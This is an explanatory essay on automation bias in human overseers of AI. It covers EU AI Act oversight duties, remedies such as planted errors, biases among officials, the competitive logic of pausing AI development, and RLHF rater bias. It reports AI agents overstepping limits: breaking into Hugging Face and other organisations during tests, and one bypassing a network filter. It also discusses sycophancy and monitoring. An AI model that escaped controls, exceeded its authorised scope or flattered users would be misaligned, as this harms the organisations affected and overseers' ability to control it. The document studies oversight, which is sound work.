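Most analysts did not describe the agent's part in their decisions, although they remembered most of those decisions accurately. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. An auditor who read only their explanations would have had little chance of seeing how much the agent had contributed.

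### Can it be bias if both answers are defensible?

Automation bias is usually defined as following wrong advice or missing a problem. Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge that research on over-reliance normally compares people's choices with a right answer, which their trial did not have. If both options are equally good, following the agent saves time without making the choice worse. TecnoAndroid adds that people can accept a convincing, methodologically sound argument without giving up their independence. A junior analyst would probably regard taking the same advice from a respected colleague as learning.

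The trial had no group that worked with a human colleague assigned the same opinions, so it can't show that people defer to AI more than they would to a person. In Spatola's experiments, human expertise influenced decisions more strongly than algorithmic expertise did, so a persuasive colleague might have scored higher than 86 per cent.

The agents' influence could be smaller in ordinary work than in the trial, because the researchers deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences to measure the effect, and because the cooperative was imaginary, so no farmer lost anything. The trial also used only one task, one profession and one model, Claude Opus 4.8. Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. That weakens the protection against choosing an analysis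 to suit the results, although an effect of 72 points hardly depends on small statistical choices.

Anthropic's commercial interest is less straightforward here than in the August test, which favoured a feature the company was about to make the default. The new result could worry customers who want their experts to stay in charge, but it comes from a trial of Anthropic's own product, run by researchers at the company and its fellows programme.

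The 86 per cent isn't a measure of damage, because the agent may also have helped. Another 11 analysts chose to work without AI. Mediafax reports that 6 of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with 3 of the 50 who used the agent, and that the 11 took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used it. The 11 had less experience on average, so the comparison can't separate the agent's contribution from the analysts' own skill.

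A better reason for concern is that many people may use the same model. If ten analysts choose independently between two defensible methods, with equal odds of picking either, the chance that all ten agree is about 0.2 per cent. A policymaker who sees them disagree can tell that the conclusion depends on the method. If all ten instead use AI agents that favour the same method, and each agent chooses it 86 per cent of the time, the chance that all ten agree rises to about 22 per cent. A government that commissioned ten studies to get ten independent opinions would then get closer to one, even though no analyst had made an error.

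## Can law and design correct the overseer's bias?

On current evidence, law and design can only partly correct the overseer's bias. The EU's AI Act will require companies to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but people who know about the bias can still miss errors. Experiments give more support to changing the task, for example by having people decide before they see the AI's answer. Most such changes take extra time, annoy people or lead them to reject good advice along with the bad.

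### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. People must be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the provider, the company that develops the system, must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

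- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults
- "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has separate duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias.

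None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the July amendments postponed them without changing the wording of Article 14. The *Article 26* page of another guide to the law gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

### Why awareness is hard to enforce

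Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. They found nothing in its drafting history to explain why it names only automation bias, when an overseer may also distrust a good system. Lawmakers may have thought it better for an overseer to wrongly reject a system's advice than to wrongly follow it. But a provider could then comply by making its system express more doubt than it should, and the deployer and the public would bear the consequences of the extra rejections.

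The duty to enable awareness of automation bias falls on the provider, although the bias appears in the deployer's workplace. Research links the bias to tiredness, workload, training and whether people must answer for their decisions. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but few of these factors. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that deployers have a matching duty under Article 26, because an overseer can hardly be competent if she doesn't know about a bias that the same law singles out. Their reading is plausible, but no court has confirmed it.

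Suppose a bank's overseer approves a loan refusal that turns out to be wrong. To prove a breach, a regulator might have to show that she was unaware of her own bias. One wrong approval is weak evidence of that, since careful people make mistakes too. Psychologists detect automation bias by comparing many decisions, usually in an experiment, which would be slow and expensive to repeat for every case. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses instead. An expert could check what the company had told the overseer and use time stamps to see how long she spent on each file. If she approved 60 files in ten minutes, it would hardly matter whether she was aware of her bias.

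Often nobody can say what the unbiased decision would have been. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from earlier work, a hiring system's provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. The system invites 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men to interview, so the women's rate is only 75 per cent of the men's. But inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and EU discrimination law depends more on context than on fixed ratios. An overseer who accepts the list may have trusted the system too much or judged the case sensibly.

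Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so merely notifying overseers that people tend to trust machines too much shouldn't count as compliance if the notice changes nothing. They want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on under-reliance. Ideally, companies would test each oversight arrangement for automation bias. Since lawmakers are unlikely to demand that everywhere, the alternative is a checklist of causes and remedies, verified by psychologists.

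The law also leaves a gap in who has to comply. A provider can declare that a system on the sensitive list is not high-risk if, for example, it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. This exemption is risky because automation bias may lead people to let a tool meant only to support a decision determine it. Laux and Ruschemeier would require providers to check for this before claiming the exemption.

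### Does human oversight excuse bad systems?

Green (2022) doubts that better wording would be enough. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he reviewed 41 policies and argued that governments allow controversial algorithms on the condition that a person supervises them, even though the evidence suggests that people can't supervise them as required. In his view, the condition makes an algorithm look safe without fixing it, and lets the agency and the vendor blame the official who clicked "approve" when something goes wrong. Elish (2019) called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

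Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before adopting it. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject the algorithm. This would stop agencies from using an untested overseer to excuse a weak system. It would also slow the adoption of useful systems, and reviewers cannot foresee every fault that will appear in use.

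Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, defend human review for reasons that don't depend entirely on how many errors it catches. They point out that an AI system has no legal personality, so victims need a person or organisation to hold responsible. A person can also consider circumstances that the system has no information about. Their example is a teacher who talks to a failing student and finds that he has a learning disability or looks after his siblings. They accept that overseers may trust the system too much or lack the time and knowledge to challenge it, and they conclude that the Act only partly achieves these aims.

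Accountability can make people more careful. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. But it is fair to hold someone responsible only for what she can influence. According to Sterz, Baum and colleagues in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), an effective overseer must be able to change the outcome, know enough to judge it, control her own attention and want to do the job well. Gaube, Langer and colleagues warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that an overseer without the power to act is responsible for harm she can't prevent.

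Discretion doesn't guarantee fairness either. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) found that algorithmic risk scores for criminal defendants led people to raise their own risk estimates for black defendants and lower them for white ones.

The case for human review seems strongest when someone contests a decision. An official who hears an appeal has an advantage over one who approves every case, because the applicant can tell her what the system missed. Errors are probably also more common among appealed cases, so she has more reason to look for them. But appeals don't help people who never learn that a system got their case wrong. European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in many fully automated decisions. In its 2023 ruling on the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision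 if a lender relies heavily on it. Having a person sign off may therefore not be enough to avoid these rules.

### Warnings, training and a second overseer

Training about automation bias has had mixed results. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues trained some participants in a simulated flight task about the bias. The training reduced errors of commission (following wrong advice) but not errors of omission (missing unflagged problems). That makes sense if people follow wrong advice because of a belief that training can correct, but miss unflagged problems because they have stopped looking.

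Experiencing an automated aid's failures may correct an overseer's bias better than a warning does. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to diagnose faults in a simulated plant. They told one group that the aid could fail and let the other experience failures during training. The group that experienced failures checked the aid's advice more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely. Including the failures in the training took little extra effort. But this was a small laboratory study, and more thorough checking takes extra time on every later case.

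Another remedy is to add a second person. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. But Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews made as many automation errors as people working alone. Their crews worked together, whereas the law requires separate checks, which should help if the two people make different mistakes. If each independently catches half the false matches, together they catch three-quarters, but if they overlook the same ones, they still catch only half. EU or national law can waive the requirement for police, border and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users.

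### Explanations, and deciding before the AI does

Explanations can make an AI's wrong answers more convincing, though designers often hope they will help the overseer notice mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right.

Explanations work better when they make checking easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five studies with 731 people who solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much quicker to verify. This fits the last chapter's point that people check more when checking takes less effort. For a hiring system, a link to the line in an applicant's CV that supports a claim should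 be more useful than a paragraph of reasoning, which takes time to read and may itself be wrong.

Making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's stops them from anchoring on its suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this design with 199 people, along with one that made them wait for the AI's answer and one that showed it only on request. As a group, the three designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction may reject the most effective one.

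Asking people to record their own view before seeing the AI's can also make them rely on the AI too little. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI advice. Those who recorded their own view first were less likely to agree with the AI, even when it was right, and found its advice less useful. Surprisingly, they took no longer over the task. The extra step would probably add more time in other jobs. A radiologist can form a view of an X-ray quickly, but a programmer who had to write her own solution before seeing the agent's would lose most of the benefit of having an agent.

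### Planted errors, lighter workloads and whole plans

Airports project images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags to keep security staff alert and see what they miss. The idea has experimental support. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people from missing rare objects, and most failed. A short burst of practice worked when targets were common and people learned at once whether they had been right. It kept them more willing to report a target after targets became rare again. But they hadn't become better at telling targets from harmless objects, so this willingness also brings more false alarms.

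If one case in 100 contains a planted error, reviewers have about 1 per cent more work, plus the practice sessions. Somebody also has to create realistic errors and make sure none takes effect. Getting overseers to accept the tests may be harder. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend planted errors but warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge staff. Overseers might accept the tests more readily if a missed error led to a break or more training instead of a bad appraisal.

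The evidence for limiting workload is less direct. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians and found that the chance of accepting a computerised reminder fell by 30 per cent with each additional reminder in the same visit. The researchers didn't assign the reminders at random, so busier or more complicated visits may explain part of the fall. The study suggests that adding warnings could make each one less effective, but it doesn't show how many cases a person can oversee well.

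Time pressure can also make thorough review impossible. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. To give reviewers twice as long per answer, an employer would need twice as many staff or would have to check only half the answers. It could choose the answers where mistakes matter most, such as borderline fails.

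Boredom is another obstacle. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI assistant's conversations with 159 students. A filter that let the tutors choose which conversations to read made the work more stimulating, and they liked sharing examples with one another. They still doubted that their feedback mattered, which was reasonable, since the university used it to update the assistant only once. The study was small and did not measure how many errors the tutors caught, so it provides better evidence about motivation than about safety.

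A reviewer can save time by approving an agent's whole plan instead of every step. Programmers reject plans far more often than single commands, but that doesn't show that they catch more dangerous actions. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used AI agents for simulated everyday tasks such as booking flights. The agents could work well when the plan was good and people had some part in carrying it out, but people could easily misjudge plans that only looked plausible. The agent may also depart from an approved plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. So plan review still needs an automatic check that stops the agent when it does something outside the plan.

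### Does overseeing AI wear away the skill it needs?

Training and better interfaces depend on an overseer who can still recognise a good answer. Mitchell and colleagues claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise AI do less of the work themselves, so they lose the skill and awareness they need to spot mistakes. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial automation, where operators of more capable machines get less practice but must still take over in the hardest cases.

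Mitchell and colleagues add that AI developers may make the problem worse if they train their systems on overseers' approvals. A tired overseer approves fluent, confident summaries without checking them. If developers treat those approvals as a sign of quality, the next system will produce more such summaries. This mechanism is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues don't show that it has happened with any particular system.

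This position paper reviews other people's research and reports no new experiment. Much of that research concerns people who use AI, not people assigned to supervise it. One study found weaker connectivity between brain regions when people wrote essays with a language model, but this doesn't show that they would be worse at checking someone else's essay. Other evidence is programmers' own reports of losing concentration.

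Better evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the centres introduced an AI tool and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The researchers didn't assign AI at random, so changes in patients or workload may have contributed. The doctors had also used AI to help them search, whereas an overseer watches an agent work. The result makes deskilling a serious possibility for overseers but doesn't establish how fast or how often it happens.

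Mitchell and colleagues' proposals go beyond this evidence. They recommend more than twenty measures, including regular work without AI, enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and separating the overseer from anyone who benefits from an approval. Some, such as tracking whether overseers ask for more information when the stakes rise, are new ideas that nobody seems to have tested as a remedy. Regular work without AI is sensible where an overseer may have to take over, as a doctor might if the software failed, but one day of it a fortnight takes up a tenth of the overseer's working time. For an overseer who would never do the task herself, practice at finding the system's mistakes may be a better use of that day.

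### How could a regulator tell whether oversight works?

The easiest method is a checklist. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists checks such as confirming that a person can take control of the system at any time. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has a guideline on Article 14 of the Act. Such checks can reveal that a system has no stop button, but they can't show that anyone would press one in time.

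The alternative is to test the overseers. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), Langer, Lazar and Baum describe studies in which overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect and correct its errors. Such tests require expertise that small firms lack, and the results may not carry over to another job or the next version of the system. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and testing only if its results are unclear. Basing the decision to test on the possible harm would be safer, because an ineffective arrangement can clearly pass a checklist.

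Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe. A regulator therefore has to count the good outputs the overseer rejects as well as the errors she misses. In a hypothetical case, 100 of 10,000 outputs are wrong.

| Arrangement | Errors missed | Good outputs rejected | Total mistakes | Total if a missed error counts ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
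| No overseer | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Strict overseer | 20 | 99 | 119 | 299 |
| Lenient overseer | 60 | 10 | 70 | 610 |

The strict overseer catches 80 per cent of the errors, but she wrongly rejects so many correct decisions that there are more mistakes in total than there would have been without her. If a missed error is ten times as bad as a wrong rejection, she is still the best choice. So the regulator has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is before it can set a pass mark.

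Signal detection theory, which Gaube and colleagues apply to monitoring, can show whether a remedy has improved someone's judgement or only made her more suspicious. Let H be the share of errors she catches and F the share of good outputs she rejects. Her ability to tell them apart is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. If a warning makes her reject more of everything, H and F both rise and d′ stays roughly the same. If she learns to recognise errors, d′ rises. A trial of training that reports only the errors caught can't distinguish the two.

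Planted errors are a practical way to measure H, but they must be rare, or the overseers will be more alert than usual. An agency with 100 overseers who each review 500 cases a month could hide one error in each person's cases. If they caught 80 of the 100, the true rate would probably lie between 71 and 87 per cent. To measure F, experts could re-examine a random sample of the outputs that overseers rejected to estimate how many good ones they turned down. The agency should repeat the test after a major update and after several months of use, because overseers can come to rely more on the system and lose skill.

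For decisions with no agreed right answer, the agency could reuse old files and randomly vary the AI's recommendation, much as Anthropic's researchers did with their analysts. If people's decisions nearly always changed with the recommendation, their review would add little independent judgement, even if no single decision was clearly wrong.

These tests could also supply the evidence that Green wants before an agency adopts a system. If the overseers prevent no harm in the tests, the regulator should assess the system as if it had no overseers. A person might still hear appeals, but the agency would have to make the system safe enough by other means or not use it.

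## Do biases found in individuals explain what companies and governments do?

A test showing that overseers miss errors achieves little unless their organisation acts on the result. Experiments on individuals only partly explain whether the organisation will do so. Politicians and officials show some of the classic biases about as strongly as the public does, but a company can make a dangerous decision even when everyone in it judges the danger correctly.

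### Do professionals do better than the public?

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave the same decision problems to citizens and to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. Two of the researchers write in Good Authority (*This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies*, 2018) that the politicians answered in face-to-face interviews, so their staff could hardly have answered for them. The table gives results from the *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*.

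| Choice | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble in the disease problem, described as gains | 41% | 36% |
| Gamble in the disease problem, described as losses | 80% | 71% |
| Extend a loan programme that has lost money | 84% | 71% |
| Keep whichever economic plan is the status quo | 67% | 64% |

Changing the wording shifted politicians' choices by 39 percentage points and citizens' by 35, so political experience did not protect against framing. According to the article's abstract, politicians stick to the status quo more than citizens do. The evidence for this is weaker than the abstract suggests, because the margins of error for the two figures, 67 and 64 per cent, overlap.

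Sheffer and colleagues interpret the loan result as a stronger sunk-cost bias among politicians. In their scenario, a $500 million programme has returned $50 million or $200 million less than planned. Officials ask for another $100 million and expect it to recover both the shortfall and the new money. Anyone who believes this projection should approve the request, whatever the government has already spent, so the politicians may just have trusted the projection more than citizens did. A sunk-cost bias should also grow with the loss, yet slightly fewer politicians voted to continue when the shortfall was $200 million (81 per cent) than when it was $50 million (86 per cent), though the difference could be chance.

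Kertzer (2022) compared elites with the public across many such paired experiments. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, report that the two groups reacted differently in only 19 of his 162 comparisons. However, many of the experiments had little effect on either group. Of the 139 comparisons they considered relevant, only 28 showed a clear effect on the public. The groups differed in 43 per cent of those 28, though differences are easier to find in comparisons selected because one group reacted strongly.

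Well-known psychological biases seem to carry over better than other effects. When Guntermann and Lenz combined similar results, 24 concerned such biases, and elites and the public differed on 5 of them. They differed on 27 of the other 66. (These counts come before any correction for the number of tests.)

Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020) quotes Kertzer's claim that many differences in political attitudes between elites and the public reflect the elites' backgrounds rather than their knowledge. If officials and voters disagree about AI, a researcher should compare officials and voters of similar age and education before attributing the disagreement to the officials' expertise.

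Banuri, Dercon and Gauri found framing effects, sunk-cost bias and confirmation bias (the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes) among staff of the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development. The confirmation bias followed the officials' political leanings, although their job was to give impartial advice. Expertise can even make some judgements worse. *How to Represent*, a dissertation on elected politicians, reports that Swedish representatives with more expertise in a field were less able to voice the public's preferences in it, and attributes this to overconfidence.

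### Does expertise help people use AI advice?

Training may do more against automation bias. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 members of the public in nine countries to decide within seconds whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. People with the least AI background changed their answer after 20 per cent of the AI's suggestions. The figure was 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the advice was right or wrong at random, so the results show how much people relied on it, not whether they relied on it too much.

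They saw no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently from the public, but a follow-up suggests that military personnel do. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjustment for practice scores and other differences.

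Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the gap. It could also come from how the academy selects its students, or from timing, since the cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. The cadets were also still students, and no lives depended on their answers.

The study also reports that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44 and 45 per cent of trials. Those figures look doubtful as a measure of distrust, because the advice was correct in only about half the trials and people would have had to reject nearly nine in ten correct suggestions. The count probably includes people whose first answer was already right, so they had nothing to change.

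Judges often disregard algorithmic advice. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed research on tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, and found that the tools had changed pretrial and sentencing decisions modestly at most. Judges could disregard the tools without being biased against algorithms, because they have information about a case that the tool lacks, and the pretrial tools are only moderately accurate. Given one defendant who will reoffend or fail to appear and one who won't, these tools rate the first as riskier about 64 to 73 per cent of the time. Few studies show when a judge's override improves the decision.

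Gain-loss framing still affects politicians and officials, while the tendency to follow wrong AI advice seems to shrink with training. The evidence on sunk costs is too ambiguous to show whether that bias persists or shrinks.

### How organisations cancel or amplify errors

In *From Biased Bureaucrats to Mindful Mandarins*, Dercon (2016) presented the experiments on development officials but cautioned that the results "don't mean that organizations are biased". A committee can do better or worse than its members, depending on whether their errors are independent or come from a shared source. Suppose five people vote on whether a model is safe to release, and each has a 70 per cent chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. But if they all read the same misleading test report, and it lowers each person's chance of being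 right to 40 per cent, the majority will be right only about 32 per cent of the time.

Discussion has a similar limit. A World Bank brief describes a small follow-up in which British development officials answered the questions alone and then in pairs. In pairs, they no longer showed the sunk-cost bias and their accuracy on the confirmation-bias task rose by 12 per cent, but the framing effect didn't change. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions a second time.

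Groupthink can stop a discussion from correcting its members' errors. The psychologist Irving Janis used the term for the tendency of people in close-knit groups to suppress their doubts to preserve agreement. He based the idea largely on foreign-policy disasters, such as the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. Because he started from failures, his cases can't show how often equally close-knit groups decide well.

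Organisations can also gradually come to accept a danger without anyone suppressing a doubt. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Space shuttle engineers found that hot gas was damaging rubber seals in the booster rockets, damage the design did not allow for. The shuttles kept returning safely, so the engineers and their managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. In January 1986 a seal failed and seven astronauts died. An AI company could likewise come to accept its agents escaping their test environments if they often did so without causing harm.

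Sometimes the error comes from an organisation's procedures. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. The automated identification system had made mistakes, and the units routinely left it on its automatic settings. Testing the operators for automation bias would not have identified this practice as a cause.

Competition quickly corrects some errors, such as mispricing a product, because the firm loses customers and learns why. It is worse at correcting errors that rarely cause harm but can be disastrous when they do. If a shortcut carries a 2 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe, about 90 per cent of the firms that take it will still be in business after five years, and they will have grown faster than careful rivals. Having more competitors also raises the chance that at least one makes a dangerous mistake. If each of ten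 developers has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them releases it.

### Why would a developer keep training a model it considers dangerous?

Several AI companies acknowledge that their technology could cause a catastrophe and develop it anyway. One explanation is bias, since executives may be too optimistic about their own safeguards or unwilling to abandon a project that has already cost billions. But no one has published measurements of optimism among AI executives, and the sunk-cost effect was small when Many Labs tested it.

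A strategic explanation requires no error. In an example with invented numbers, two firms must each decide whether to pause or continue. If both make the same choice, each has a business worth 50. If only one continues, its business is worth 90 and its rival's is worth 10. Each firm that continues adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, in which both firms lose 100 instead. A firm that continues alone therefore has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 100 = 71. The table shows one firm's expected payoff in each case.

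| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Firm pauses | 50 | −1 |
| Firm continues | 71 | 20 |

Whatever its rival does, each firm gets 21 more by continuing than by pausing. Both therefore continue and get 20 each, with a 20 per cent chance of disaster, although each would get 50 if both paused. They know the risk exactly, and neither counts what it has already spent.

The same reasoning leads to a different conclusion if the firms expect to meet again and can see each other's choices. A firm that breaks a mutual pause gains 21 once but then loses 30 in every later round, assuming its rival never pauses again. Keeping the pause is the better choice if the chance of each further round is more than about 41 per cent. A firm that expects the first powerful system to end the race has little reason to wait for later rounds.

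Both explanations predict that the developer continues, so that fact can't decide between them. Other observations could.

| What to look for | Optimism or sunk cost | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's private risk forecasts | Too low when checked against events | Roughly accurate |
| Its view of a binding limit on all firms | Unnecessary | Welcome |
| Two projects with equal prospects but unequal past spending | It prefers the one that has cost more | It treats them alike |

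The spending comparison is difficult because a company that has already built a data centre can finish its project for less money, which may be reason enough to continue. A company can also be biased and under competitive pressure at the same time.

### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This condition fits the strategic account because a firm with a large lead over its rivals loses less by waiting. But executives who wanted to continue for other reasons could also point to their competitors, so the change doesn't prove that account.

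Later that year, companies did pause some of their work. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI then paused part of its newest models' training for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

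There is no sign that either company waited for a rival to agree, whereas the firms in the game never pause alone. But these pauses were short and partial, so they probably did the companies little harm. The incidents may also have changed the payoffs by showing that the risk was higher than the companies had thought and threatening their standing with customers and regulators. Optimistic executives would also have paused after such a shock.

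OpenAI's decisions in September are harder to explain as gestures that required little sacrifice. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September. OpenAI said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. The company then dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic released a new model on 22 September and Google announced one on 30 September.

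OpenAI's open-ended pause while rivals move ahead is evidence against a strong sunk-cost bias, against the idea that the company had come to accept escapes as normal, and against the claim that competition always forces firms to continue. But OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, and customers might not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so even a purely selfish firm could have decided to wait.

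Statements from the companies' leaders fit the game better. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. In the game, too, each firm would welcome a pause that bound everyone but wouldn't start one alone. Evaluators could help if they could confirm that a rival had stopped.

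Governments may face the same problem with each other. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). That could help each country learn more about the other, but it doesn't limit AI training.

Forecasts that the companies' staff wrote down before the incidents would be more informative than anything their leaders said afterwards. Optimism would be a good explanation if the staff had put the chance of such an escape at 1 in 1,000, but not if they had put it at 1 in 10 and carried on.

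### Why the remedy depends on the cause

A company with biased managers could ask outsiders to estimate the risk, or let someone who didn't start a project decide whether to continue it. These measures would change nothing in the game, because both firms already estimate the risk correctly. Correcting an optimistic firm's estimate would change its decision only if each firm that continued really added more than about 21 percentage points to the chance of disaster, because below that level a well-informed firm also continues.

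Changing the incentives can work on firms that judge the risk correctly, but if some firms misjudge it, the form of the incentive matters. Suppose the law made each firm liable for more of the damage, so that a disaster cost it 1,000 instead of 100. A firm that knew the risk was 10 points would pause, but one that wrongly believed it was 2 points would still expect to gain about 18 by continuing. A fine of 40 for continuing would stop both, because a firm would expect the fine whatever it believed about the risk. The fine would work only if regulators could detect which firms were still training and enforce the fine against firms in other countries.

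## Do AI systems take on the biases of the people who train them?

AI systems take on some of the biases of the people who train them, because developers hire people to rate answers and train models on those ratings. For example, raters slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, and training can magnify that preference. But when a model's answers resemble a biased person's, the cause is often something other than the raters' biases.

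### How ratings shape a model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers from a language model and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly people would rate any answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. Anything that influences the raters' choices can therefore affect the language model's answers, whether or not it makes them better.

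*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, gives a preference for length as an example of a bias that AI systems can take on from the people who train them. Reward models tend to favour longer answers. This may be a side effect of raters rewarding informative answers, which are often long, but raters may also like length for its own sake, especially when they are tired or can't easily judge the content. Shah and colleagues also suggest that people favour views like their own, which would lead them to reward agreement. They list other biases that could matter, including risk aversion and the influence of whatever a rater read first or last, but don't measure any of them in raters.

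Raters also reward mistakes they don't notice. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a study in which people missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, even with unlimited time.

### Do raters prefer flattery?

Sycophancy is agreeing with users when the facts or the situation call for disagreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found it in five AI assistants and concluded that human preferences were one of several causes.

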